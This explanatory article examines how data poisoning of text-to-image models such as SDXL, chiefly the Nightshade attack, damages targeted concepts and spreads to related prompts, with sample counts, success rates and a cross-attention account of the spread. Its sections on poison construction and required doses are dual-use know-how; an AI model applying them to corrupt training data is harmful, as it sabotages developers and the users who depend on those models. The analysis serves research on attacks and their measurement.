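# How poisoning one prompt of a text-to-image model damages other prompts

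## What does it mean to poison a prompt, and what would it mean for the damage to spread?

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, is one family of such models. These models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images, many gathered from the web, so anyone who posts images online may end up supplying training data. Data poisoning means supplying such data deliberately to teach the model something false.

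Suppose an attacker adds poison samples to a model's training data. These are image-caption pairs that tie captions about dogs to the visual features of cats. A model that trains on enough of them draws a cat when a user asks for a dog. It also fails on "puppy" and "husky", although the attacker targeted neither word. "Dog" is the poisoned concept and "cat" is the destination concept. A concept can be any word or short phrase that names an object or a style, so "cubism" can be a target too.

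Much of the evidence on how far such damage spreads comes from one group at the University of Chicago. The group built its attack, Nightshade, for artists who do not want AI companies to train on their work, released it in October 2023 and published it in 2024. According to Ben Zhao, one of its creators, hundreds of thousands of people have downloaded the tool (Scientific American, *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*).

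### From caption to picture

Most of the models in these experiments are latent diffusion models, a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the caption into a text embedding, which consists of one list of numbers for each word or word fragment. Captions with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. The image generator, which in these models is a network called a U-Net, learns to remove noise from latents.

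In training, the system takes an image's latent, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, and hands the noisy result $z_t$ to the generator along with the noise level $t$ and the embedding $\tau(y)$ of the caption $y$. The generator guesses the noise, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the average error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

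The caption helps the generator by narrowing down what a noisy latent could show. If "dog" captions are repeatedly paired with cat latents, the generator reduces its error by denoising toward a cat when the caption is "dog". To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt's embedding. The autoencoder then decodes the resulting latent into an image.

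The embedding enters the generator through cross-attention. Each region of the half-formed image supplies a query $Q$, and each word of the prompt supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The softmax converts a region's match with each word into a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the region receives the weighted average of the words' values. Learned matrices produce $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and training on poison samples can change those matrices.

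Researchers can plot the weights for a single word as a map over the image. Ding, Li and colleagues from the Chicago group did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a follow-up paper, *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024). They trained the model further on 20,000 samples, including 200 that taught it to draw a chandelier for "bird". The map for "bird" traced the outline of a bird in the clean model and a chandelier in the poisoned one. A third model, in which they had poisoned "fish" towards "bicycle", still drew a bird with a normal map. This suggests that poisoning the word for one animal does not automatically affect the word for another, though the example covers only one prompt and one random seed.

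The text encoder and the autoencoder usually stay frozen while the generator trains. SDXL, the 2023 Stable Diffusion model at the centre of the Nightshade experiments, fits this pattern. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) describe two ready-made text encoders from the CLIP family (models that learn to match images with text) and a generator that works in a fixed latent space. When these components are frozen, poison cannot push the embedding of "dog" towards that of "cat". The embedding of "puppy" also stays exactly the same, so any damage to that prompt must happen in the generator.

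Ding and colleagues treat both encoders as fixed even for models trained from scratch, but Rombach and colleagues originally trained the text encoder together with the generator. The Nightshade group's from-scratch model follows the Rombach design, so I would not rely heavily on the frozen-encoder assumption for that model.

The newest generators no longer use a U-Net. MOSS-Image, an open model from October 2026, still has a frozen text encoder and a frozen autoencoder, but the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes joint self-attention, in which text and image form one sequence and every element can attend to every other. Part of that attention still runs from the image to the words, and *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) treats this part as equivalent to the older cross-attention. Current models therefore still have a route from word to picture, but this does not show that the numbers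 from 2023 apply to them.

### Two kinds of poison, two kinds of training

The crude kind of poison, called "dirty-label", pairs an image with the wrong caption, such as a photo of a cat with "a dog on the grass". Anyone who looks at the pair can see the problem. "Clean-label" poison pairs a correct caption with what looks like an ordinary photo of a dog, but small changes to the pixels have shifted the image's features so that its latent resembles a cat's. Since the generator trains on latents, it still learns to associate "dog" with cat features. This method depends on how a model extracts features. Micah Goldblum, a computer scientist at New York University who did not work on Nightshade, told Scientific American that changes in future models could make such tools obsolete.

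Current captioning practice probably weakens the crude kind of poison more than the perturbed kind. When MOSS-Image's developers had both an original caption and machine-written ones for an image, they used the machine-written ones 80% of the time. A captioning model given a picture of a cat will write "cat", whatever the attacker wrote. A perturbed picture of a dog still looks like a dog, so the model is more likely to give it the caption the attacker wants.

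Poison can enter when a developer trains a model from scratch or later updates an existing model with new data. *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today’s AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), a dissertation that restates the Nightshade group's work, describes the group's tests of both cases. The group trained one model from scratch on one million image-caption pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean samples related to each concept under attack. It also updated three existing models, including SDXL, with 100,000 pairs each. Those models had already been trained on about 986,000 related samples per concept, so the poison had to overwrite concepts they had learned well.

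Many developers now add a further training stage that tunes the model on which images people prefer. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) taught Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump when prompted for a "joker", then ran clean preference training on "joker" prompts, and the attack gradually weakened. SDXL's developers reported no such stage, so attack results on SDXL may overstate how much of an attack would survive in a finished model today.

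### How much poison one concept takes

With mismatched captions, 500 poison samples gave an attack success rate of 82% by human judgement on the model trained from scratch, and 1,000 samples gave 98%. On the three existing models, the attack needed 750 samples to reach about 85% and 1,000 to reach more than 90%. SDXL's pictures showed only weak effects with 500 samples.

Nightshade's attack, which uses perturbed images, needs far fewer. About 100 are enough for a highly successful attack on SDXL, and Shan reports a high chance of turning "car" into "cow" with 50. The attack needs fewer images because the group selected and optimised them to influence training in the same direction, not because they are disguised. Ordinary images vary a great deal in composition and wording, so they partly cancel one another's influence.

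So few samples can work because few training images concern any one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million pairs, "dog" accounts for about 0.1% of the pairs, and over 92% of nouns each account for less than 0.04%. At the "dog" rate, an update of 100,000 pairs would contain about 100 clean dog images, so the poison would only have to outweigh those.

This single-concept result has outside support from Duan and colleagues, who ran Nightshade as a comparison for their own attack. They wanted to add something to a picture (strawberries for "fruit", blood for "traffic accident") rather than replace its subject. Across six such goals, the unwanted addition appeared in 44% to 91% of SDXL's images, compared with 2% to 27% before poisoning. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has the newer transformer design, it appeared in 52% to 94%.

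### Measuring the damage

Attack success rate is the share of generated images that do not show the prompted concept, as judged by a CLIP-based classifier or by human raters. The two measurements can differ. In the from-scratch test with 500 mismatched samples, the classifier-based rate was 77%, five points below the rate from human raters. The rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. If the prompt is "dog", a perfect image of a cat and an image of coloured noise both count as successful attacks. It can also miss damage to image quality, since a puppy with a distorted face may still be classified as a puppy.

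CLIP score replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how closely the CLIP model's embeddings of the image and the prompt agree. It is a poor measure of image quality, and it can barely change even when the content changes a lot. When Duan and colleagues ran their own attack, the score on the affected prompts fell by only 5.5% on SDXL and 3.0% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The small drop is partly justified, since a bowl of strawberries is still fruit. But the score may also miss some of SDXL's errors, because SDXL itself uses CLIP encoders to process prompts.

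FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares whole sets of images. A separate network reduces every image to a list of features. With $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance of the reference images' features, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for those of the generated images,

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

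A lower FID is better. The formula doesn't use the prompts, so a model that drew every dog as a cat and every cat as a dog could keep a good FID on a balanced set. FID can also rise without a general loss of quality. It rose by about 20% on the prompts that Duan's group attacked, which the group attributes to the changed content. FID also depends on the choice of reference images, so clean SDXL's score of 51 against that group's set of 1,920 pictures from another generator can't be compared with an FID from a different set-up.

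SDXL's developers distrusted both automatic scores. In their user study, people chose one of the two SDXL versions over Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 about 85% of the time, but neither FID nor CLIP score reflected the improvement. Both scores should still change a good deal if a model produces noise, but human judgement is the safer way to assess mild damage to a neighbouring word.

### Two claims about spread

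Bleed-through is damage that spreads from a poisoned concept to related prompts the attacker did not target. Shan reports that poisoning "fantasy art" also damages images for "dragon" and for the name of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, with limited effect on unrelated prompts. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) also found that poisoning spreads to non-targeted prompts, so the evidence does not come only from Shan's group in Chicago.

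General collapse is a much stronger claim, that after enough separate attacks on one model (250 in the Chicago group's SDXL example), the model can no longer produce meaningful images for prompts in general. The group calls this "model implosion". "Model collapse" usually means the decline of a model trained repeatedly on its own output. Ding and colleagues also distinguish the two, noting that model collapse sets in after a long series of training rounds, while implosion follows a single round on poisoned data.

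The two claims are hard to separate in practice. Once an attacker has poisoned hundreds of common concepts, an ordinary prompt is likely to be close to at least one of them, so a ruined image may only show bleed-through from that concept. Evidence for general collapse has to come from prompts that are far from every poisoned concept. The Chicago group measures this by embedding distance, the straight-line distance between two text embeddings, and counts concepts more than 4.8 apart as unrelated. It based that cut-off on the distances between synonyms.

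## How far does damage to one concept reach?

A user whose model can no longer draw a dog might ask for a puppy instead. The Nightshade group argues that this workaround fails because of bleed-through. To see how far the damage reaches, they poisoned a concept in SDXL and then tested the model on about 2,000 concepts, some close to the target but most far from it.

Each attack used 100, 200 or 300 of Nightshade's perturbed images. The group prompted the poisoned model for pictures of every concept and used the CLIP-based classifier to count the failures. The table gives the average attack success rate at each embedding distance from the poisoned concept. The first row is the poisoned concept itself.

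| Embedding distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poison samples | 200 poison samples | 300 poison samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Above 0, up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Above 3, up to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| Above 6, up to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Above 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The 5% in the bottom row is probably ordinary error, since clean models also fail this test on up to 8% of images. Models sometimes draw the wrong thing, and the classifier sometimes mislabels a correct image. By this measure, a single attack leaves the great majority of concepts undamaged.

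By contrast, with 200 samples, the five concepts nearest the target fail almost as often as the target itself, so switching to a near-synonym would rarely help. Beyond those five, the failure rate falls with distance from the target. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, a separate study, also found that the side effects on untargeted prompts shrank in every case as the prompts became less similar to the target. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) lists "wolf" and "puppy" among the concepts damaged by an attack on "dog", but it cites the Nightshade paper for this, so it adds no new measurement.

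Concepts at a distance of 6 to 9 from the poisoned concept lie beyond the group's 4.8 cut-off for unrelated concepts, yet more than a third of their images fail at 200 poison samples and more than half at 300. If both distances use the same scale, the cut-off is too low to rule out damage from the attack. This matters for any test of general collapse, because a ruined prompt at a distance of 7 from the nearest poisoned concept could still result from ordinary bleed-through.

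The sample counts are specific to this set-up. 300 poison samples made up about 0.3% of the 100,000 pairs used to update SDXL. In October 2023, Zhao said in MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* that attackers would need thousands of samples to do real damage to larger models, which train on billions of images.

### How many concepts does one attack cost?

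A failure rate of 36% across 52 concepts can mean more total damage than a rate of 94% across five. Converting each rate into an equivalent number of wholly lost concepts makes them comparable. The totals below were calculated from the Nightshade group's table; the group did not report them.

Let $n_b$ be the number of concepts in distance band $b$, $r_b$ their average failure rate, and $r_{\text{far}}$ the rate for concepts beyond 9, which serves as the background. The loss is then

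$$\text{Loss} = \sum_b n_b\,(r_b - r_{\text{far}})$$

With 200 samples, the background failure rate is 5%. The target contributes 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91 of a concept. The five nearest concepts contribute 5 × 0.89, or about 4.5, and the next 13 contribute 13 × 0.74, or about 9.6. The 52 concepts at distances between 6 and 9 contribute 52 × 0.31, or about 16.1. The total is about 31, so the damage is roughly equivalent to 31 concepts failing completely and the rest being unaffected.

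| Distance band | Loss at 100 samples | Loss at 200 samples | Loss at 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Up to 3 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 to 6 | 8.3 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| 6 to 9 | 8.8 | 16.1 | 25.5 |
| **Total** | **21.5** | **31.1** | **41.6** |

So one attack does damage equivalent to losing about 22, 31 or 42 concepts, between 1% and 2% of the list. The first 100 samples do about half as much damage as 300 do.

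The 6-to-9 band accounts for 43% of the loss outside the target at 100 samples, 53% at 200 and 63% at 300, so someone who checked only the closest synonyms would miss much of the damage. Once the target is nearly ruined, extra poison mostly damages concepts far from it. Going from 200 to 300 samples raises the target's failure rate by one percentage point but adds the equivalent of ten lost concepts, about 90% of it in the 6-to-9 band.

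These totals depend heavily on the assumption that concepts beyond 9 suffer no damage. There are 1,929 of them, so one percentage point of damage there would equal about 19 lost concepts. Their failure rate rises from 5% to 6% at 300 samples. If the poison caused that increase, the total would be about 62 instead of 42. A one-point change between rounded averages is weak evidence either way, so this test would hardly detect an attack that did a little harm to a very large number of concepts.

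The totals also depend on which concepts are on the list. A list with more dog breeds would produce a higher count for an attack on "dog", even for the same model. The calculation also weights every concept equally, although users ask for some far more often than others.

The group also reports only an average for each band, without the spread between concepts. A rate of 36% could mean that each of the 52 concepts fails about a third of the time, that about a third of them always fail and the others work normally, or some mixture of the two. In the first case, if each image fails independently, a user who made four attempts would get at least one good picture 98% of the time. In the second, a user who asked for one of the ruined concepts would never get one.

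Some pictures that pass the test may also be distorted. According to MIT Technology Review, 50 poisoned dog images made Stable Diffusion draw dogs with too many limbs and cartoonish faces, but it took 300 to make the dogs look like cats.

Some direct evidence suggests that CLIP overlooks such flaws. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025) used a linear regression on CLIP's image embeddings to predict how people had rated 953 AI-generated paintings for visible defects, such as extra fingers. The regression explained almost none of the variation in the ratings. The test covered only paintings, and a better detector than a linear one might find more in the same embeddings. Still, the Nightshade group's classifier also relies on CLIP, so the failure rates measured with it may understate the damage to neighbouring concepts, where distorted pictures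 of the right subject seem especially likely.

### Related prompts in different words

Poisoning one prompt can damage prompts on the same subject even if they share no words with it. The attack on "fantasy art" also damaged prompts that asked for a dragon, a Lord of the Rings castle or one of Michael Whelan's paintings.

The poison damaged prompts naming a painter associated with fantasy, but the model could still produce the style of Van Gogh, who has no such association. This shows that the attack had not simply broken every prompt that names a painter.

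The evidence for this example, however, is only a side-by-side comparison of images from the clean and poisoned models. The images clearly differ, which can show that damage to a related prompt is possible but not how often it happens. A different random seed might give a better or worse picture, and damage to "fantasy art" might spread further than damage to most concepts. The contrast with Van Gogh has the same weakness.

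The group also ran a larger test with 195 artists from 28 styles. It poisoned the styles, then prompted the model with the artists' names without mentioning the style. With 200 poison samples, the reported attack success rates were between 91% and 96%. Taken at face value, these rates mean that poisoning a style damages prompts that name its artists almost as badly as prompts that name the style itself.

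In the distance test, the 1,929 distant concepts show how often the classifier registers a failure when there is probably nothing wrong. The artist test has neither this comparison nor a matching figure for a clean model, though it needs a baseline more than the distance test does, because CLIP is poor at recognising styles.

Asperti and colleagues tested nine versions of CLIP on their AI-generated paintings. The best version picked the intended style 48.7% of the time, and the worst 37.6%. The same versions matched 87% to 90% of the paintings to a summary of the prompt that produced them, so CLIP is much better at recognizing what a picture shows than at naming its style. Some of the style errors may come from the image generators, which do not always follow a prompt. But CLIP also struggles with paintings by people. *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?* (Strafforello,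 Soydaner and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP chose the correct style for only 24.57% of paintings from WikiArt, an online collection that covers 27 styles.

If the Nightshade group's classifier was as accurate as the best version in the first of these studies, it would count about 51% of a clean model's images as failures, and poisoning would add 40 to 45 percentage points. At the accuracy measured on WikiArt, the clean failure rate would be about 75%, and poisoning would add only 16 to 21 points. A classifier that picked one of 28 styles at random would count 96% of images as failures, whatever the model drew.

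These figures illustrate the problem and are not estimates of the true effect. The group's classifier may have done better, since the clean models failed on at most 8% of images in the general tests. But those tests included objects as well as styles, and their prompts named the concept directly. An artist's name is a much less precise description of what the picture should look like.

The test can be loose for an artist who worked in many styles. Strafforello and colleagues list 11 for Picasso, from Impressionism and Realism to two kinds of Cubism. If the test labels his work as Cubist, a convincing picture in the manner of his realist work counts as a successful attack. Many of CLIP's other mistakes are also between similar styles, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism, where a viewer might see little wrong with the picture.

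Asking CLIP to name the artist instead of the style would not solve the problem. In the same study, CLIP identified the right painter for 26% of the WikiArt images, although it reached 63% on a small set of works that art historians consider especially important. It would be better to run the same 195 names through an unpoisoned SDXL and compare its failure rate with the poisoned model's. Human raters could then look at a sample of pictures from both models.

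Without that comparison, the artist test adds less evidence to the fantasy-art example than its size suggests. The two results agree, and poisoning a style plausibly damages prompts for many of its artists, but how many and how badly is uncertain.

### The choice of captions changes the reach

Bleed-through depends on how the attacker chooses captions as well as on the model. In one variant of the attack, the group took the captions for its poison samples from a wider neighbourhood around the target concept, which increased the damage to nearby concepts. The failure rates in the distance test therefore apply to SDXL under one way of choosing captions, and would differ under another.

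Some of the extra damage may come from training on related concepts directly, not from damage spreading to them. If the wider pool for "dog" includes captions about wolves, some of the poison also trains the model on "wolf". The ordinary attack could have a milder version of this problem, since a caption about a dog usually contains other words. Counting how often each damaged concept appears in the poison captions would help separate the effect of direct training from damage that spreads between concepts.

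Whether an attacker wants the damage to spread depends on their purpose. Artists who use Nightshade to deter AI companies benefit when it spreads, because the poisoned model becomes less useful and users can't easily avoid the damage by rephrasing a prompt. Spread is a drawback for someone who wants a model to misbehave on one prompt without anyone noticing. According to *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, side effects on other prompts could alert the owner of an image service, who would then not deploy the compromised model.

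## Why would training on one word change what another word produces?

When the text encoder is frozen, poisoning "dog" can damage "puppy" only by changing the image generator's weights, which process both words. The simplest explanation of this bleed-through involves only one set of those weights, the matrix that turns a word's embedding into its value in cross-attention.

### One matrix for every word

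Let $e$ be the embedding of "dog" and $W$ the matrix that turns embeddings into values. The word's value is $v = We$. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from image models, explains that the keys come from a second matrix in the same way. The same $W$ processes every word of every prompt, so the generator has no separate entry for "dog" that an attacker could change on its own.

Suppose the generator trains on one poison sample that pairs "dog" with a cat's features. Training works out how the error would respond to a small change in the value of "dog". The result is an error signal $g$, a vector that points in the direction in which the error grows fastest. Because $v = We$, the matching signal for the matrix is $g e^\top$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts a small multiple of it:

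$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\, g e^\top$$

Now take another word, "puppy", with embedding $e'$. Its new value is

$$W_{\text{new}}\,e' = We' - \eta\, g\,(e \cdot e')$$

The first term is the old value of "puppy". The second is a shift in the same direction as the shift for "dog", multiplied by the dot product $e \cdot e'$, which measures how much the two embeddings overlap.

If all embeddings have length one, "dog" has an overlap of 1 with itself and receives the full shift. A neighbour with an overlap of 0.8 receives 80% of it, and a distant word with an overlap of 0.2 receives 20%. Only a word whose embedding is at right angles to that of "dog" receives no shift. The calculation also implies that pictures from a damaged "puppy" prompt should start to look like cats. The failure rates in the Nightshade group's distance test can't confirm this, because they include any wrong picture.

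More poison on "dog" increases all these shifts in proportion. Suppose a picture turns into a cat once a word's value has moved halfway to the value of "cat". The neighbour with an overlap of 0.8 fails when "dog" has moved 62.5% of the way, and a word with an overlap of 0.55 fails at about 91%. The word with an overlap of 0.2 never fails. In the distance test, going from 200 to 300 poison samples hardly affected the target but ruined many more concepts further away. This could be because the target had already passed its threshold while the other concepts were still approaching theirs.

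The error signal is larger when the new value lies further from the old one, so the choice of destination should matter too. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion to replace unwanted concepts, such as the dog breed "English springer", with other concepts. They used an image classifier to check 500 images of each of 25 concepts. Other concepts were damaged least when the replacement was closely related to the erased concept, such as another spaniel, and more when it was unrelated. Nightshade uses unrelated destinations, which by this reasoning should increase bleed-through.

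The dot product is symmetric, so equal training on either of two words should shift the other by the same proportion. This doesn't fit so well with another of Bui and colleagues' results, that erasing one concept could harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. Part of the reason may be that some concepts tolerate less shift than others, even if overlap sets the size of the shift. "Bell cote" and "oboe", which the original model drew recognisably only about 60% of the time, deteriorated whichever concept the researchers erased.

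### What the calculation leaves out

A real generator has many cross-attention layers, each with its own matrices, and training changes the key matrices as well as the value matrices. Changing a word's key alters how strongly each region of the image responds to that word. Each region's attention weights add up to one, so more weight on one word means less on the others. Training also changes the layers that then process the result.

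The embedding for "dog" also depends on the words before it. *STEDiff* (2026) explains that the CLIP text encoder reads from left to right, so each token's embedding includes information from earlier words, and the marker at the end of the prompt includes information from the whole caption. The paper reports that one such marker holds enough information to generate a similar image. Poison can therefore spread between captions that are similar as a whole, as well as between similar nouns.

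The start marker has nothing before it, so its embedding is the same in every prompt. Any change that training makes through this marker therefore reaches every prompt in full. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) concludes that the start marker carries no meaning and mainly adjusts how much attention the other tokens receive. Shared opening words also have identical embeddings, as in "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a seashell", so a poison caption that opens with "a photo of a" also trains on part of the seashell prompt.

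The largest omission is probably the clean data. Clean pictures of puppies produce error signals that push "puppy" back towards its proper value. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found in *Nightshade* that the amount of poison needed against a concept rose in proportion to the clean data on related concepts, averaging about 2% of that data. But the repair can be slow. When they poisoned a concept in Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples and then trained the model further on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. The clean samples were drawn at random, so few would have concerned the poisoned concept.

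If clean data protects related words in the same way, the name of a rare dog breed should be damaged more than "puppy" when both overlap equally with the poisoned word. The distance test reports only averages by distance, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Does every prompt overlap with every other?

Measurements of CLIP suggest that its embeddings of unrelated words overlap, though estimates of how much vary. Without any overlap, an attack on "dog" could not affect "seashell" through the value matrix.

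*When Text and Images Don't Mix* (Goodge, Hooi and Ng, 2024) compared ten everyday labels, such as "airplane" and "cat", with 1,850 labels from the ImageNet collection. Most of the pairs were unrelated, yet their average cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling each embedding to length one, was around 0.75. A picture and its correct label scored only about 0.25. Every text began with "This is a photo of a", which probably raised the similarity between texts. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) used natural captions and found a lower average of around 0.3. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) also notes that CLIP embeddings point in a common direction much less than those of ordinary language models.

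All these figures are for the summary embedding that CLIP uses to compare a text with an image. Stable Diffusion uses the embeddings of all the tokens, as *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out, so the figures apply to it only roughly.

Taken literally, they would mean that an unrelated word receives between 30% and 75% of the shift for "dog". That is hard to reconcile with the distance test, in which about 1,900 distant concepts failed no more often than expected from a clean model. Much of the overlap probably comes from a component that all the embeddings share.

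Write each embedding as $e = m + d$, where $m$ is the average of all embeddings and $d$ is what distinguishes this one. If the distinctive parts are at right angles to the average, then

$$e \cdot e' = \lVert m \rVert^2 + d \cdot d'$$

Suppose unrelated words overlap by 0.75, all of it from $m$. The distinctive part of each unit-length embedding then has a squared length of 0.25. A neighbour whose total overlap with "dog" is 0.95 shares 0.20 of that 0.25, or 80%, while an unrelated word shares none.

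Every clean sample, whatever its caption, trains the matrix on $m$ and so helps undo the common shift, but only clean samples about dogs and similar things do much to undo the distinctive shift. In an update with 100,000 clean pairs and a few hundred poison samples, the clean data should undo most of the common shift. "Puppy" would still receive 80% of whatever shift remained for "dog", and "seashell" almost nothing. *SpLiCE* gives this some support, since subtracting the mean brought the average similarity between captions to zero. None of these papers checked whether the cancellation happens in a poisoned model.

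If it is incomplete, each attack leaves every prompt slightly shifted, and the total shift depends on the directions of the individual ones. A hundred equal shifts in the same direction add up to 100 times a single shift, but a hundred in random directions typically add up to only about ten times, because they partly cancel. One attack that moved unrelated prompts by 5% of a full shift would be hard to detect, but a hundred would move them by about 50% if the directions were random and by 500% if they were all the same.

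*HOSE* (2026), a paper on concept removal, predicts less interference than this. It argues that unrelated concepts should barely overlap because embeddings have so many dimensions, although related concepts may share directions. Its experiments mainly remove one concept at a time, so they hardly test the claim.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*. They removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one after another, by redirecting each name to "person". Each edit changed only cross-attention's value matrices and, like the training step above, was one output direction multiplied by one input direction. After each series, they generated images for 1,000 captions unrelated to the celebrities.

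The CLIP score on those captions fell from 26.5 to 22.1 with SPEED, a standard editing method, and to 13.2 with UCE, another standard method. Wu's group then added two constraints to SPEED. One stopped the edits from changing the value of "person", and the other steered each new edit away from the output directions of earlier ones. The score recovered to 26.2. Because the constraints target interference between edits, the recovery is good evidence that interference in a shared matrix can damage prompts nobody meant to change.

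This evidence is an imperfect guide to poisoning. All 100 edits used the same replacement, and protecting that replacement brought most of the recovery. Nightshade attacks redirect prompts to many different concepts, so more of their shifts should cancel out. The edits also weren't accompanied by training on clean images, which could repair the damage. The size of the shift did not reliably predict image quality either. On the unrelated captions, UCE ended with slightly less measured interference than the constrained method, but its images were far worse.

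### Links between words that are not alike

Some bleed-through may not depend on similar embeddings. The most obvious other cause is that the model also trains directly on the other words in the poison captions. Poisoning "dog" should then also damage words that recur in those captions, such as "grass", even if their embeddings are far from that of "dog".

The ordinary Nightshade attack limits this effect by choosing captions with embeddings close to the target concept's. The variant that uses a wider pool of captions is the closest thing to a test of the effect. With 100 samples, it raised the failure rate by 9 points, to 78%, for concepts at a distance of 3 to 6 from the target, and by 10 points, to 32%, for those at 6 to 9. The rates for the target and for concepts beyond 9 barely changed. Direct training on related words would explain this, but the wider pool also changes the average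 embedding of the poison captions, so the shared matrix could produce the same pattern.

Concepts can also share visual features. A generator probably draws a dog's fur and a wolf's fur with many of the same weights, both inside and outside cross-attention. If poisoning changes those weights, images of things that look alike should deteriorate together, even when their names have little in common. *Nightshade* suggests something similar for very broad features. Diffusion models first generate coarse features, such as those of a medium-sized animal, and fill in the details later, so an attack on "fantasy art" might slightly harm all artwork.

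Work on concept removal fits this account. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that removing "cup" cut accuracy for "wine glass" from over 90% to under 50% with every method tested. Upman et al. (2026) likewise warn in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* that some interventions are too coarse to separate a concept from neighbours with the same visual structure. But cups and wine glasses are similar in both meaning and appearance. A cleaner test would poison "orange" and look for damage to "basketball", which is similar only in appearance.

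Words can also become linked because they occur together in training data. If many captions pair a painter's name with "fantasy art", the generator learns to connect both with the same kind of picture. Poison that changes how the generator renders that kind of picture could then affect the name, even if the embeddings of the name and the phrase barely overlap. *RealEra* (2024) gives an example in which the prompt "Mission Impossible" can make a model draw Tom Cruise.

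This route predicts that prompts naming an artist should fail more often when an attacker poisons that artist's style, and the Nightshade group tested 195 artists to show this. The test had no baseline from an unpoisoned model, but comparing its results at different doses partly makes up for that. On SDXL, the failure rate for artists' names was 77% with 100 poison samples, 92% with 200 and 99% with 300. The other three models started at 80% or 81% and ended between 96% and 99%. Unless a little poison improves pictures, SDXL's failure rate before poisoning was at most 77%, so 300 samples raised it by at least 22 percentage points. Poisoning a style therefore does damage the artist's name, but the full size of the damage is unknown.

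The cause is less clear. Shan and colleagues say that "dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart in embedding space, but they give no distances between the artists and their styles. CLIP also learned from captioned images, so it may already place "Picasso" near "cubism". To isolate the effect of co-occurrence, researchers would need to compare artists whose names are equally far from a style in embedding space but appear with it more or less often.

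### The same spread without an attacker

Ordinary training can cause similar damage. The DreamBooth method teaches a model one particular subject, such as someone's pet, from three to five photos. The captions combine a rare word, which becomes the subject's name, with the word for its class, such as "dog". After training, a request for any dog may produce something like that pet, a problem researchers call language drift.

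According to *SingleInsert* (2023), the drift occurs because training pulls the class word, as well as the subject's name, towards the new photos. *DreamBooth* (2022) counters this by also training the model on varied examples of the class, a technique called prior preservation that substantially reduced the drift in a test with 15 subjects. The extra examples play the same role as clean data in a poisoning attack.

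Language drift in this narrow sense occurs because the caption includes an extra word, "dog", which becomes part of the text the model trains on. Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, looked for damage beyond the class named in the caption. They taught Stable Diffusion ten concepts, such as a lamp and a cat, each in a separate run with five images. They then used each model as a classifier by testing which label best helped it remove noise from a photo. The table shows the average accuracy across the ten runs, with the largest drop for any single class in brackets.

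| Photo collection | Original model | After DreamBooth | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 75.9% (32 points) | 80.0% (17 points) |
| Flowers | 50.0% | 46.6% (64 points) | 47.7% (66 points) |
| Pets | 86.9% | 82.6% (36 points) | 83.5% (34 points) |
| Food | 71.1% | 65.5% (56 points) | 65.3% (56 points) |

The Custom Diffusion column matters most for the shared-matrix explanation because, within the generator, that method changes only the key and value matrices of cross-attention. It did about as much damage as DreamBooth on three of the four collections, so changes to those matrices are enough to spread damage to concepts outside the training images. These changes may not be the main cause when training changes the whole generator, as it does in DreamBooth. Repeating a Nightshade attack with all other weights frozen would show how much of the bleed-through changes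 to these matrices can produce.

These models were trained without malicious data, and both methods included prior preservation. But a drop in classification accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model can no longer draw something. In a separate comparison of generated images, Laria and colleagues found changes across a wide range of prompts, with larger changes for concepts close to the new subject. This agrees with the poisoning results and with the finding by Bui's group that strong damage stayed near the erased concept.

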